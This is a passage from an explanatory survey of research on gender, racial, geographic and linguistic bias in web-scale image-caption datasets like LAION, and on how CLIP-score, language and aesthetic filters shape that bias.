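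Markedness makes the pictures captioned with the plain word more skewed than the pictures as a whole. Suppose that 90 of 100 photographs of mechanics show men, and that six of the ten photographs of women are captioned "female mechanic". The plain caption "mechanic" then goes with 90 men and four women, so men make up 96 percent of its pictures instead of 90 percent. A model is also trained on the other six captions, but there it can link the woman in the picture to the word "female" rather than to "mechanic".

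CLIP shows some signs of having learned this convention. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) tested whether CLIP matched photographs of faces more closely to "a photo of a person" or to the same text with the person's race added. For white faces, the plain text was the better match 51, 54 and 33 percent of the time in three sets of photographs. In two of the sets, it was the better match significantly less often for other groups. The paper concludes that white is CLIP's default race, although even for white faces the plain text matched better only about half the time at best.

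### Counting people in LAION-400M

Searching captions for "man" or "white" misses people whose gender or race is not in the caption. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, therefore labelled people from the images instead. Their copy of LAION-400M, the predecessor of LAION-5B, contained about 376 million of its image-text pairs. A detection program drew a box around each person it found. The team discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels become unreliable below that size, and kept 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

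To label gender, the researchers had three vision-language models sort three million sample boxes into "female", "male", "mixed" and "unclear". They picked 100,000 boxes on which all three models agreed, accepting two votes out of three for some of the rare "mixed" cases. They trained a smaller classifier on these boxes and used it to label the whole dataset.

For race and ethnicity, the researchers first searched the captions for countries and terms associated with each of seven groups. A box entered the training set only if all three models gave it the same label and that label matched the caption. About 33.5 percent of candidates for the Black category met this condition, compared with only 2.7 percent for the Latino category. The classifier therefore learned from people whose appearance matched what the models associated with each group.

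On boxes held back from training, the gender classifier matched the models' agreed labels 97 percent of the time and the race classifier 87 percent. Two people also independently labelled 648 images. Girrbach and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when labels match no more often than by chance and 1 when they always match. For race and ethnicity, the classifier's agreement with the two people averaged 0.64, and the people's agreement with each other was 0.65. The classifier thus did about as well as a third person would on a question that people often answer differently. Neither person labelled anyone female whom the classifier had labelled male, or the reverse. Most disagreements over gender occurred where the classifier had guessed from clothing and the people chose "unclear".

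About 42 percent of the boxes showed men and 35 percent showed women. Only 17 percent of the images showed both, so most captions accompany people of one gender. White people were the largest labelled ethnic group, at about 28 percent of boxes, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. The classifier labelled more than half of the boxes "unclear", and White people make up over half of the rest. Their true share may be higher, because the classifier wrongly labelled White people "unclear" more often than it did other groups. The proportions were similar when the team ran the same classifiers on CC12M, a separate web collection of 12 million pairs.

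### Crime words and the tone of captions

These labels allowed Girrbach and colleagues to measure which words accompany which people, and the gender balance beside a word turned out to predict much of the gender skew in models trained on such data. For crime, they drew up a list of 63 words, found every caption that contained one, and compared each group's share of those pictures with its usual share:

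$$\Delta_g=\frac{P(g\mid \text{crime word})}{P(g)}-1$$

The share of men rose by 57 percent relative to its usual level. The share of Black people rose by 51 percent, and that of Middle Eastern people by 206 percent, to about three times its usual level. The shares of Southeast Asian (20 percent), Latino (19 percent) and South Asian people (13 percent) rose less. The shares of White and East Asian people both fell by 22 percent.

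A crime word in a caption doesn't necessarily describe the person in the picture. The list includes "terrorist" and "thief", but also "prosecution" and "corruption", which could accompany a photograph of a lawyer or a minister, and "battery", which can mean the kind in a phone. The results show who appears alongside crime words, but not whether the captions accuse them of crimes. However, a model that learns by matching words with pictures may not make that distinction.

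The researchers also scored the captions' tone with VADER, a program that uses a word list and a set of rules to rate text as positive or negative. They left out captions that scored zero. Among the rest, 21 percent of captions for pictures of women were negative, compared with 33 percent for pictures of men. Captions for pictures of Middle Eastern people were negative most often, at 40 percent. Pictures of Southeast Asian and White people had the most positive captions on average.

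Although the average for women is favourable, the data also contain a good deal of abuse. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) reported in *Multimodal datasets* that LAION-400M contained pictures and text depicting rape, as well as pornography, ethnic slurs and malign stereotypes. Girrbach and colleagues describe a 2023 follow-up in which Birhane's team ran a hate-speech classifier on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12 million from LAION-2B, and measured the share scoring above a threshold. Hateful text was more common in the larger dataset, so collecting more of the web had not diluted it.

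Girrbach and colleagues applied the same measure to all of LAION-400M and found higher scores for pictures of women than of men at every threshold. Many of the high scores came from sexual content, and the classifier specifically detects hatred of women and immigrants, so it could easily miss abuse aimed at men. Even so, captions for women were more positive on average and also more likely to be hateful or sexualised.

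### Topics and pointwise mutual information

To find associations without choosing the words in advance, Girrbach and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a group i and a topic t occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,t)=\log\frac{P(i,t)}{P(i)\,P(t)}$$

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 captions describe people from a certain group and 50 of the 1,000 mention cricket. If the two were unrelated, about five captions would describe the group and mention cricket. If 20 captions do, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log(0.020 / (0.100 × 0.050)) = log 4, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. A PMI of zero would mean no association, and a negative value would mean that the two occur together less often than expected by chance. A topic can have a high PMI with a group even if most of the group's captions don't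 mention it, as with the 80 of 100 captions here that don't mention cricket.

The team had a vision-language model describe each person in the dataset, since alt-text rarely describes individuals. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, broke the descriptions down into recurring features, and the team matched these to a list of 2,392 topics. The table lists some of the topics with the highest PMI for each group.

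| Group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | basketball, assault and injury | gymnastics, poverty and hunger |
| East Asian | comics, video games | comics, Chinese culture |
| Latino | bull riding, luxury cars | women's rights, nutrition |
| Middle Eastern | Islam, weapons, the military | Islam, archaeology |
| South Asian | cricket, Indian religions | traditional music, Bollywood |
| Southeast Asian | Buddhism, martial arts, labour | markets, fruit and vegetables |
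| White | ageing, ice hockey, management | pregnancy, flowers, beauty pageants |

Girrbach and colleagues note that several topics associated with White people, such as ageing and pregnancy, are not specific to any culture. They take this as further evidence that White people are the default in the dataset. The topics associated with other groups are more often a religion, a regional sport or a social problem.

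The method makes some odd matches. It linked Southeast Asian people with the programming language Java, evidently because of the Indonesian island, and the team could not explain why "volcanic eruption" ranked high for Black women. The descriptions may also contain the captioning model's own biases, which the team could not fully separate from the content of the pictures. Crime words were rare, at no more than 0.3 percent, but appeared nearly three times as often for men as for women and twice as often for Middle Eastern people as for White people.

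### Faces in LAION-5B

The larger LAION-5B has a similar skew. For *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) sampled about a million links from a cleaned version that LAION released in 2024, half from the English part and half from the multilingual part. Fewer than half of the links still worked, and they got 79,902 usable faces from those images.

The researchers ran two face classifiers. One labelled 57 to 61 percent of the faces male, depending on the part of the dataset, and the other labelled more than 70 percent male. Sampling error could account for only about half a percentage point, so most of this gap must come from the classifiers. Both labelled 50 to 60 percent of the faces White. This isn't directly comparable with the 28 percent reported for LAION-400M, because these classifiers had to assign a race to every face, whereas Girrbach and colleagues could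 answer "unclear". The multilingual part of the dataset was slightly more varied in race and age than the English part, and more male.

Age and gender were closely connected. Women were over-represented among younger adults and men among older ones, with the crossover at age 30 or 40 depending on the classifier. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also used software to classify facial expressions and measured associations on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means none. Men were associated with anger (0.42) and women with happiness (0.19). However, the software was only 66 percent accurate on its own benchmark, and if it tends to misclassify men's faces as angry, that error would create some of the association.

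### Comparing web pictures with text, opinion and the census

These skews could match the world, or they could arise when people choose pictures for the web. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, tested this with 3,495 words for kinds of people, such as "nurse", "banker" and "neighbour". They took the top 100 Google Images results for each word and paid workers to label the gender of the faces. For comparison, they measured how closely each word was associated with words for men and women in Google News text. Both measures ran from −1 (entirely female) to 1 (entirely male).

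For 685 occupations that the researchers could match to US labour statistics, the average gender score was 0 in the text, 0.08 in the workforce and 0.15 in the pictures. The last two scores correspond to a workforce that was 54 percent male and pictures that were about 57.5 percent male. Across all the words the researchers could compare, the pictures were also more strongly gendered than the text, for both male-typed and female-typed words.

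Unlike the comparison with the workforce, the comparison with text depends partly on scaling, because the researchers stretched the text scores so that the most female word scored −1 and the most male word scored 1. Google also chose which pictures appeared in the top 100, whereas LAION took its pictures from Common Crawl. But Guilbeault and colleagues found the same pattern in pictures from Wikipedia and the film database IMDb, so Google's ranking is unlikely to explain all of it. At least some of the skew therefore exists on the web before a dataset builder filters anything.

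Popular expectations may explain why. When the researchers asked 2,500 people which gender they expected in each category, the answers leaned only slightly less male than the pictures did. The pictures came most often from personal blogs, followed by business, news and stock-photo sites. Guilbeault and colleagues suggest that people prefer familiar, typical images. A blogger who needs a picture of a plumber, for example, will probably choose one that readers immediately recognise as a plumber.

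Pictures can also strengthen these expectations. In an experiment with 423 Americans, people who searched for pictures of occupations afterwards associated those jobs more strongly with one gender than people who searched for text did. For the word "model", the average gender rating was −0.62 after picture searches and −0.32 after text searches. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) later examined 1.4 million online images and videos and found that women looked younger than men, especially in high-status occupations. This matches the age pattern in LAION-5B.

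### Which countries appear

Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, studied which countries appear in three large English-language datasets, including the English part of LAION-5B. They looked at captions for 20 common subjects, such as houses, roads and kitchens. A language model picked out place names and used a geographical database to assign each to a country, and a classifier removed pictures that didn't show the subject. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0 percent of the captions that named a place, African countries for 3.8 percent and South American countries for 1.8 percent.

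A country's share of the captions correlated strongly with its total economic output (0.82). In the LAION data, the correlations with output per person (0.22), population (0.26) and the number of internet users (0.34) were much weaker. Language also matters, and in LAION's Spanish captions South America's share was 26.4 percent.

For eight subjects, Basu and colleagues could compare the captions with real-world figures, such as the number of houses in each country. On average, a third of countries had less than two-thirds of the share those figures would give them.

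More than half of the captions in LAION's English part named no place, including 17 percent of those for hotels and 83 percent of those for kitchens. This resembles markedness, because someone who posts a picture of a kitchen for readers in the same country has little reason to name the country. If that is the usual reason for the omission, the pictures without a named place may be even more concentrated in a few rich English-speaking countries than the pictures with one, but captions alone can't show whether they are.

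The ranking of countries depends on the search terms. Girrbach and colleagues searched LAION-400M's captions only for the names and adjectives of countries, and China came first, ahead of France and the United States. A caption that mentions Texas would count towards the United States under Basu and colleagues' method but not under this one. Fewer than a quarter of the pictures whose captions mentioned China showed people, and when Girrbach and colleagues counted only pictures with people in them, the United States came first.

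How often a country appears in training data is a poor guide to how it is portrayed. Norway appeared more often than Mexico in LAION, but its pictures were less varied and mostly showed mountains, scenic views and bridges. The captions for Mexico covered a wider range of themes, including the police and migrants.

Pictures of poorer countries may also come disproportionately from outsiders. A tourist and a stallholder may photograph different things at the same Nairobi market, since visitors tend to photograph what is unlike home, but both pictures count as Kenyan. Basu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that web pictures of African countries often reflect Western perspectives instead of local ones. That is thin evidence for a general claim about poorer countries, and none of the dataset audits described here recorded who took the pictures.

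### Associations that reflect news or real conditions

Some of these associations have an innocent explanation. Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge that the topics they found may reflect existing conditions, and that pictures of people who look Middle Eastern often show signs of armed conflict. A news agency does not stereotype anyone by publishing an accurately captioned photograph of soldiers in Iraq, and a model trained without such pictures could not illustrate an article about the war.

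Accurate captions can collectively misrepresent how common something is. Suppose that 1 percent of the men in a country are soldiers, but soldiers appear in 30 percent of captioned photographs of its men because foreign editors mainly want pictures of the fighting. A model that reproduced these data exactly would draw a soldier in 30 percent of its pictures of men from that country, 30 times the real rate. This skew does not require prejudice from the photographers or caption writers, but a developer who uses the pictures as a general record of the country is still making a mistake.

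News coverage is also selective in peaceful countries. *The Gender Gap Tracker*, which counts the people quoted in Canadian media, found that women made up less than 30 percent of sources on seven news sites between October 2018 and September 2020. Part of that gap may reflect who holds public office, but journalists also choose which sources to contact.

The audits cannot show how much of each association reflects the real world. Girrbach and colleagues compared crime captions with the rest of LAION-400M, so the 206 percent increase for Middle Eastern people shows a concentration within the dataset but does not measure actual crime. A better comparison is hard to find because, as *Representation Bias in Data* (2022) points out, any record of the real visual world would itself be a dataset, possibly with its own biases.

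*REVISE* describes a trade-off between showing the world as it is and showing it as people think it should be. Developers who choose the first may reasonably keep an imbalance that exists in the workforce, but they would still have to correct the surplus of soldiers in the example above and the extra men that Guilbeault and colleagues found in pictures of occupations.

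## Filters that keep well-matched and English captions

LAION-400M and LAION-5B contain only the pairs that passed a filter, so an audit of either dataset cannot separate the skew of the web from any skew the filter added. Measuring the filter's effect also requires the pairs it removed. DataComp, a benchmark in which research teams compete to build better filters, includes a public, unfiltered pool of 12.8 billion pairs called CommonPool.

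### The CLIP filter and its thresholds

The filter scores each pair with an existing CLIP model, usually OpenAI's, and keeps the pair if the cosine similarity of the image and caption vectors is above a threshold. For LAION-400M, LAION set the threshold at 0.3, slightly stricter than the 0.28 it later used for English captions. DataComp instead kept the top-scoring 30 percent of its pool. That cut-off falls at 0.281 with one version of CLIP and at 0.243 with a larger one, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which model produced it.

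According to Hong and colleagues, developers chose these thresholds to get the best results on particular tests, such as classifying the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Hong and colleagues also point out that OpenAI's documentation for CLIP put all deployed uses out of scope. Filtering by CLIP score has remained in use anyway. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) found that choosing pairs only by how informative their text was did not beat choosing them by CLIP score.

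### Why the score favours familiar pairs

The filter is meant to remove captions unrelated to the picture, such as a file name or "click here". But the score measures how well a pair fits the associations that CLIP learned in training, which is not quite the same as accuracy. Suppose CLIP associates the word "sheriff" with men, and two photographs, one of a man and one of a woman, are both captioned "sheriff at work". If the man's photograph scores 0.29 and the woman's 0.27, a threshold of 0.28 keeps only the man's in the dataset, although both captions are equally accurate.

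*DebFilter* (2026), which presents a method for changing the apparent gender of people in generated pictures, found that pictures altered to show women scored higher with a prompt that named the gender, such as "A female sheriff". Pictures that still showed men tended to score higher with the plain prompt. If web photographs behave the same way, the filter will keep a woman's picture more readily when its caption states her gender, and the pictures left with the plain word "sheriff" will include a larger share of men. Because the comparison used generated pictures, it doesn't show how many real photographs of women fall below the threshold.

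The risk grows when a model filters the training data for its next version. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) warns that this approach tends to select samples that confirm what the model has already learned, and mixes data to counteract the effect.

### Which captions and websites pass

Hong and colleagues ran the DataComp filter on a version of CommonPool with 12.8 million pairs. The filter kept 30 percent of them by design, which left 3.84 million. They compared pass rates, the share of each group's pairs that the filter keeps.

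Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay", "bisexual" or "transgender" passed much less often than captions with other identity words. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern in filters that block offensive text, but CLIP was not trained to detect such text. One possible reason is that sexual orientation rarely shows in a photograph, so even an accurate caption may match its picture poorly. Captions with "woman" or "women" passed 61 percent of the time, about twice the overall rate. It probably helps that these captions are in English and name something visible.

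The team also looked for words whose captions passed the filter at different rates depending on the gender mentioned. Captions with "technology", "career" or "person" passed more often when they also mentioned men, and captions with "girl", "queen" or "Asian" passed more often when they also mentioned women. Hong and colleagues attribute these gaps to stereotypes. That is plausible for "career", but "queen" fits a picture of a woman because queens are women, and the male list also contains "Texas" and "comfortable", which match no obvious stereotype. Chance could also explain some of the gaps, because the researchers selected the widest ones among many words, some of which may have appeared in just over 100 captions.

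Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any type of website, 20 percentage points above the next category. Well-known American and British news sites also had above-average pass rates. Stock agencies sell pictures that illustrate an idea at a glance, so a dataset that favours them may contain more typical-looking nurses and plumbers than the web as a whole, though the audit did not test for this.

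### Exclusion amplification

Hong and colleagues use the term exclusion amplification for cases in which a group is already under-represented in the raw data and the filter then removes its pairs at a higher rate. If the raw data contain n_a pictures of group a and n_b of group b, and the groups' pass rates are r_a and r_b, the ratio after filtering is

$$\frac{n_a}{n_b}\times\frac{r_a}{r_b}$$

To measure this for gender, the team ran Amazon's face-analysis software on 100,000 images, about 11,000 of which contained exactly one detected face. Male-labelled faces outnumbered female-labelled ones by 42.1 percent before filtering and by 63.9 percent afterwards. Male-labelled faces must therefore have passed the filter about 1.15 times as often (1.639 / 1.421). Pass rates of roughly 29 percent for male-labelled faces and 25 percent for female-labelled ones would fit both this ratio and the gap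 of 3.8 percentage points that the team reports.

The change looks smaller as a share of all the faces, with men making up 58.7 percent before filtering and 62.1 percent afterwards. Most of the male majority therefore existed before the filter added to it. A second labelling method, adapted from the CLIP-based method of Bianchi and colleagues, gave a similar result. The filter kept 847 of 3,070 male-labelled faces and 608 of 2,444 female-labelled ones. Male-labelled faces outnumbered female-labelled ones by 26 percent before filtering and 39 percent afterwards.

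The effect depended on age. Among the youngest people, female-labelled faces were more common than male-labelled ones and passed the filter more often. Above 20, male-labelled faces were more common and passed more often. The filter could therefore explain some of the age gap between men and women in LAION-5B, though the web pictures that Guilbeault and colleagues examined show that much of it exists before filtering.

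The results for ethnicity do not fit the pattern of exclusion amplification, which would predict a high pass rate for White people because they made up 66.8 percent of the raw sample. Using the CLIP-based labels, Hong and colleagues found that the filter removed pictures of Asian people most often, followed by White, Latino and Black people. Black men had a pass rate of 35 percent and Black women 29 percent. Markedness might explain part of this order, because captions seldom mention race when the person is White, and a caption that does mention it gives CLIP more to match. Asian people's pictures may more often have captions in languages that CLIP handles badly. The audit does not directly support either explanation, and the labels are unreliable. On test photographs, the method identified race correctly 90.6 percent of the time overall but only 65 percent for Latina women.

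Captions that mentioned better-paid or more prestigious jobs were slightly more likely to fail, which was also unexpected. An earlier study of text filters had found the opposite.

Hong and colleagues caution that a difference in pass rates shows that the filter kept a larger share of one group's pictures, but not that CLIP would score a picture differently if only the person's gender or ethnicity changed. One group's pictures may come more often from websites with well-written alt-text, and even an unbiased filter would then keep more of them. The dataset ends up with fewer pictures of the other group either way, but the remedy depends on the cause.

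### English captions and Western websites

Language had a much larger effect than gender. English captions made up 35.5 percent of a random sample and had a pass rate of 0.48, compared with 0.30 overall. They must therefore account for about 57 percent of the filtered data (0.355 × 0.48 / 0.30), and captions in all other languages together must have had a pass rate of only about 0.20. OpenAI trained CLIP on English text, so filtering with it can remove most captions in other languages even if no one decides to exclude them. Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the next-highest pass rates, perhaps because they share many words with English.

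Hong and colleagues also compared pass rates across country domains in web addresses, such as .de or .jp, and found that most of the domains with the lowest rates belonged to non-Western countries. When they repeated the comparison on English captions alone, the gaps shrank and some non-Western domains did well, but many still had low pass rates. So language explains part of the geographical skew, and something else about the pictures or captions explains the rest.

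### What models lose when they train only on English

Many developers also deliberately remove captions in other languages. In *No Filter* (2024), Pouget, Beyer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how this affects SigLIP, a relative of CLIP that uses a different loss function. They prepared three training sets from the same web collection: one with only English-captioned pairs, one with pairs in all languages, and one with the same pictures as the multilingual set but every caption machine-translated into English. They trained three models on each set, training each model on 10 billion pairs.

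The table gives the average accuracy in percent. The first four tests use pictures from many parts of the world.

| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Household items (Dollar Street) | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Common objects from six regions (GeoDE) | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five languages | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |
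| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Finding the caption for a COCO picture | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
| Finding the COCO picture for a caption | 42.9 | 38.1 | 37.8 |

English-only training hurt performance most on landmarks, where it scored 5.6 percentage points below training on the translated set. When English-only models misidentified a building, they often placed it in an English-speaking country, particularly Canada. One mistook Tehran's Milad Tower for the CN Tower in Toronto, and São Paulo's cathedral for a basilica in Montreal. The gaps for household items and common objects were much smaller, between 1.0 and 1.4 points, and almost disappeared when English-only training was compared with training on the untranslated set.

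The averages for household items hide a difference between rich and poor homes. Dollar Street records the monthly income of each household it pictures. The English-only model recognised 29.9 percent of the items from homes with under 200 dollars a month and 62.4 percent of those from the richest group, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated global data, the gap narrowed to 27.4 points.

These tests measure recognition, which Pouget and colleagues distinguish from stereotyping. They did not study stereotyping. A model could learn to recognise a stove in a Nigerian kitchen and still associate Nigeria with poverty. The results do suggest how an image generator might lack examples of ordinary kitchens outside the West, which is a different fault from attaching a false trait to those kitchens.

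### Benchmarks made of Western pictures

ImageNet and COCO contain mostly Western pictures. Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, cite a finding that 53 percent of ImageNet's images come from the United States and Great Britain. A developer who compares two filters on these benchmarks will therefore see little of the damage from losing pictures of Tehran or São Paulo. The filter that discards them leaves more training time for the dogs, cars and kitchens that appear in the tests, so its score may even rise. If the developer then keeps the filter with the higher score, the next dataset becomes narrower, though nobody intended it.

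Adding languages to a benchmark does not necessarily solve this. Pouget and colleagues also used a test with 100 pictures from each of 36 language regions. When they scored the models on English captions or English translations, the three training sets made no significant difference. Most of the non-Western pictures looked as if tourists had taken them, and 12 of the 100 from the Arab world showed cars.

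The team therefore proposed training a simple classifier on a model's image vectors for a few pictures from each country, then testing how often it correctly identifies the country of new pictures. With 25 examples per country from GeoDE, the classifier was right 23.2 percent of the time with the English-only models and 36.5 percent with the translated-data models. The English-only models had evidently not learned many of the visual details that distinguish one country from another.

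### Global training followed by English

As a remedy, Pouget and colleagues suggest training on global data first and then briefly on English pairs. They compared this with the reverse order and with mixing the two sets throughout. In each of the combined schedules below, one set supplied five-sixths of the training and the other one-sixth.

| Training data | Landmarks (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
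| English only | 43.8 | 70.4 |
| Translated global only | 49.5 | 68.2 |
| Mostly global, then English | 45.9 | 70.3 |
| Mostly English, then global | 46.2 | 68.5 |
| Mixed throughout, mostly English | 46.4 | 70.3 |

Fine-tuning the global model on English data brought ImageNet accuracy back to the English-only level but kept only about 2 of the 5.6 points gained on landmarks. Mixing English and global data did about as well, but it requires training a new model from scratch, while fine-tuning an existing global model costs less than a tenth as much. Both methods give a better compromise than an English-only model, but neither removes the trade-off between the two kinds of test.

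### Separating the CLIP score from the language filter

CLIP filtering favours English, so its effects are easily confused with those of an English-only rule. To separate the two, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained one model on 5 billion English pairs chosen by CLIP and another on 5 billion English pairs drawn at random from the same web collection.

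After both models had processed 30 billion examples, counting repeats, the CLIP-filtered one had a slightly lower average error on Western-oriented tests, 22.1 percent against 23.2, but a higher error on tests of cultural diversity, 55.0 percent against 49.5. Most of the difference on the cultural tests came from guessing where a picture was taken, where the error was 8 to 10 points higher, compared with 1 to 2 points for naming objects and landmarks. Filtering by CLIP score seems to remove variety that an English-only rule would have kept, though the effect on everyday recognition is modest. A classifier that the team trained on web data from many languages had an even higher cultural error, 61.8 percent, so the problem is not limited to CLIP.

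The gender result was the opposite. Wang and colleagues measured how often each model matched random ImageNet pictures to the label "Male" instead of "Female". The model trained on random English pairs was 31 points from an even split, while the CLIP-filtered model was 14 points away and was also closer at every earlier checkpoint. A filter that raises the share of men's faces can therefore produce a model with a weaker male default, at least on a test in which many of the pictures show no person. Wang and colleagues do not explain the result.

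### Adding other languages

Nguyen and colleagues translated 128 million captions from DataComp into English before scoring the image-caption pairs, so that the filter would not penalise other languages. This let in pictures of things that English captions seldom mention, such as the kiji, Japan's national bird, as well as different-looking examples of familiar things such as stoves.

Translating the captions improved ImageNet accuracy only when it was done before filtering. Filtering the original captions gave an accuracy of 31.6 percent. Translating the captions of those same pictures afterwards lowered it to 30.4 percent, while translating before filtering raised it to 32.9 percent. The improvement must therefore come largely from the choice of pictures. On GeoDE, accuracy rose in every region, and most in Africa.

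Unlike Pouget's team at Google, these researchers found that international data improved ImageNet results too. English-only filtering scored only 28.3 percent. The amount of data may explain the disagreement. The English-only set had 16 million pairs, while the other sets had at least 25.6 million. Pouget's team had so many English pairs that it lost little by discarding the rest.

More data and larger models also ease the conflict. Wang and colleagues compared a model that saw 100 billion different pairs once with one that saw 10 billion pairs ten times. The larger dataset raised accuracy at guessing the origin of Dollar Street pictures from 35.9 to 41.7 percent, but made no significant difference on Western-oriented tests. It also did not reduce the gender bias, as models of every size still preferred the label "Male" for about 85 percent of random pictures.

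Meta FAIR's *Meta CLIP 2* (2025) replaced the English filter with word lists for 329 languages, matching each caption against the list for its own language. This produced 5 billion pairs, about 2 billion of them in English, according to the project's slides, *MetaCLIP 2*. Smaller models trained on the mixture of languages did worse in English than English-only models, but the largest did not.

Adding captions in other languages cannot supply details that writers in every language omit. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) tested a model from Nguyen's project on skills that depend on details captions rarely state, including negation and the order of events. The model did worse than a similar one trained on LAION's English captions. Social defaults may be missing in the same way if caption writers in many countries also leave out what they consider ordinary about a person or place.

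### Filters designed for the purpose

Newer filters use models built for selecting data. The best known is the data filtering network (DFN). Its public version was trained on three collections that its developers considered high-quality, including one from the stock agency Shutterstock. Nguyen and colleagues found that models trained on data it selected performed better than models trained on data selected by OpenAI's CLIP.

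Filtering may also strengthen social associations. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) compared 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. Its bias scores measure how much closer a model places one group than another to pleasant words or pictures, in standard deviations. The choice of dataset predicted these scores better than the model's size or design did. Compared with models trained on CC12M, those trained on DFN-filtered data scored 0.61 higher, those trained on DataComp 0.36 higher, and those trained on LAION 0.33 higher.

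That ranking is weaker evidence against filters than it looks. Some of the tests compare flowers with insects, or musical instruments with weapons, and a model that interprets pictures accurately should associate flowers with pleasantness more than it does insects. A good filter could therefore raise the overall score without making the model more prejudiced. The datasets also differ in ways other than their filters. For instance, CC12M's builders replaced people's names with a generic word for a person, which removes some clues to gender and ethnicity.

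Stricter filtering does not always improve performance. *FineVision* (2025), which describes an open dataset for vision-language models, rated training examples on four measures of quality and removed those below various thresholds, but training on the full dataset gave the best results. The finding covers only those four ratings, and other ways of selecting data may work better.

*Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* suggests filtering different subgroups to different degrees. Developers could do this for languages fairly easily, because software can identify the language of most captions. For gender or ethnicity, they would first have to label the people in billions of pictures, which would introduce errors.

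## Filters that keep attractive and inoffensive images

A caption can match a picture that is blurred, ugly or obscene, so developers also filter on the picture alone. They use models that predict how much people would like it and classifiers that detect sexual or violent content. These filters bring the tastes and judgements of a few raters into the training data.

### How a picture gets an aesthetic score

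The first version of Stable Diffusion was trained on pictures that a small model, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, had rated as attractive. The predictor estimates how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" (Schuhmann 2022, *LAION-Aesthetics*).

The predictor works from the vector that CLIP's image encoder produces for a picture. A public copy of the code, IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, has five layers, each of which multiplies its input by learned weights and adds constants. Because nothing else happens between the layers when the model scores a picture, all five reduce to one weighted sum:

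$$\text{score}=w\cdot u+b$$

Here u is the CLIP vector scaled to length 1, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The score does not depend on the caption. It measures how far a picture lies along one fixed direction in CLIP's numerical space, so any association that CLIP has learned can raise or lower it.

LAION scored the 2.37 billion pictures in LAION-5B that have English captions and published those above various thresholds.

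| Minimum score | Pairs kept | Share of English-captioned pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

Stable Diffusion's developers used the set with scores of at least 5. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers often fine-tune image generators on the much smaller set with scores of at least 6.5. Some also treat 6.5 as a pass mark for generated images.

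### Whose taste the ratings record

Taylor and colleagues used public code, documentation and an unlisted YouTube video to reconstruct how Schuhmann, LAION's founder, built the predictor. It learned from three sets of ratings.

| Pictures | Number | Who rated them | Average ratings per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in contests on the website dpchallenge.com | 255,530 | Members of the site, 2002–2012 | 210.1 |
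| AI-generated pictures | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| Logos from LAION-5B | 26,730 | 18 volunteers | 1.48 |

The contest site is in English, and although nobody surveyed the raters, Taylor and colleagues conclude that most were English-speaking photographers or Western AI enthusiasts. According to the documentation for the AI-generated set, its raters probably lived mainly in the United States and Europe, and their taste leaned towards fantasy and "nerdy" subjects. The 50 most active raters supplied 87.4 percent of that set's ratings.

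Schuhmann chose the linear model because he preferred how it ranked LAION's pictures, although some more complex models predicted the ratings slightly more accurately. He also gave the three sets equal weight as a matter of taste. He presented the predictor as unfinished and invited volunteers to improve it, but LAION had released no successor by January 2026.

Contest scores are also a doubtful measure of general appeal. Voters judged each photograph against a theme, such as skyscapes, and entries on unpleasant themes such as fear tended to score lower. Photographs that divided the voters were often unconventional. The predictor learned from the average scores but was not given the themes, so it may give low scores to grim or unusual pictures, even good ones.

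### Which captions score above 6.5

Taylor and colleagues compared captions in the 6.5 set with those in the 4.5 set using pointwise mutual information, which Girrbach and colleagues applied to topics in LAION-400M. Captions that mentioned women appeared in the 6.5 set more often than expected by chance, and captions that mentioned men appeared less often. Words for Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were also more strongly associated with the 6.5 set than words for Jews and Muslims.

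Images whose captions had words for LGBTQ people were less likely to score 6.5 or higher. The 6.5 set has 15,706 captions with "woman" or "women", but only 102 with "gay", 20 with "lesbian", 9 with "transgender", 2 with "bisexual" and none with "non-binary". CLIP filtering also removes such captions at a high rate, so a dataset that passes through both filters loses some of them at each step.

Images whose captions mentioned Asian or African people scored 6.5 or higher more often than those whose captions mentioned European, Caucasian or Latino people, which doesn't fit a simple preference for white people. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor may rate such pictures more highly, or that captions rarely mention whiteness because people treat it as the default. A third possibility is that "African" often describes a landscape or an animal, and the predictor gives high scores to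 nature photography. Labelling the people in the pictures, as Girrbach and colleagues did, would help to separate these explanations.

The audit is also limited to pictures that scored at least 4.5, so it misses the half of the English-captioned data that the predictor had removed. It provides little direct evidence about the set with scores of at least 5, from which Stable Diffusion learned.

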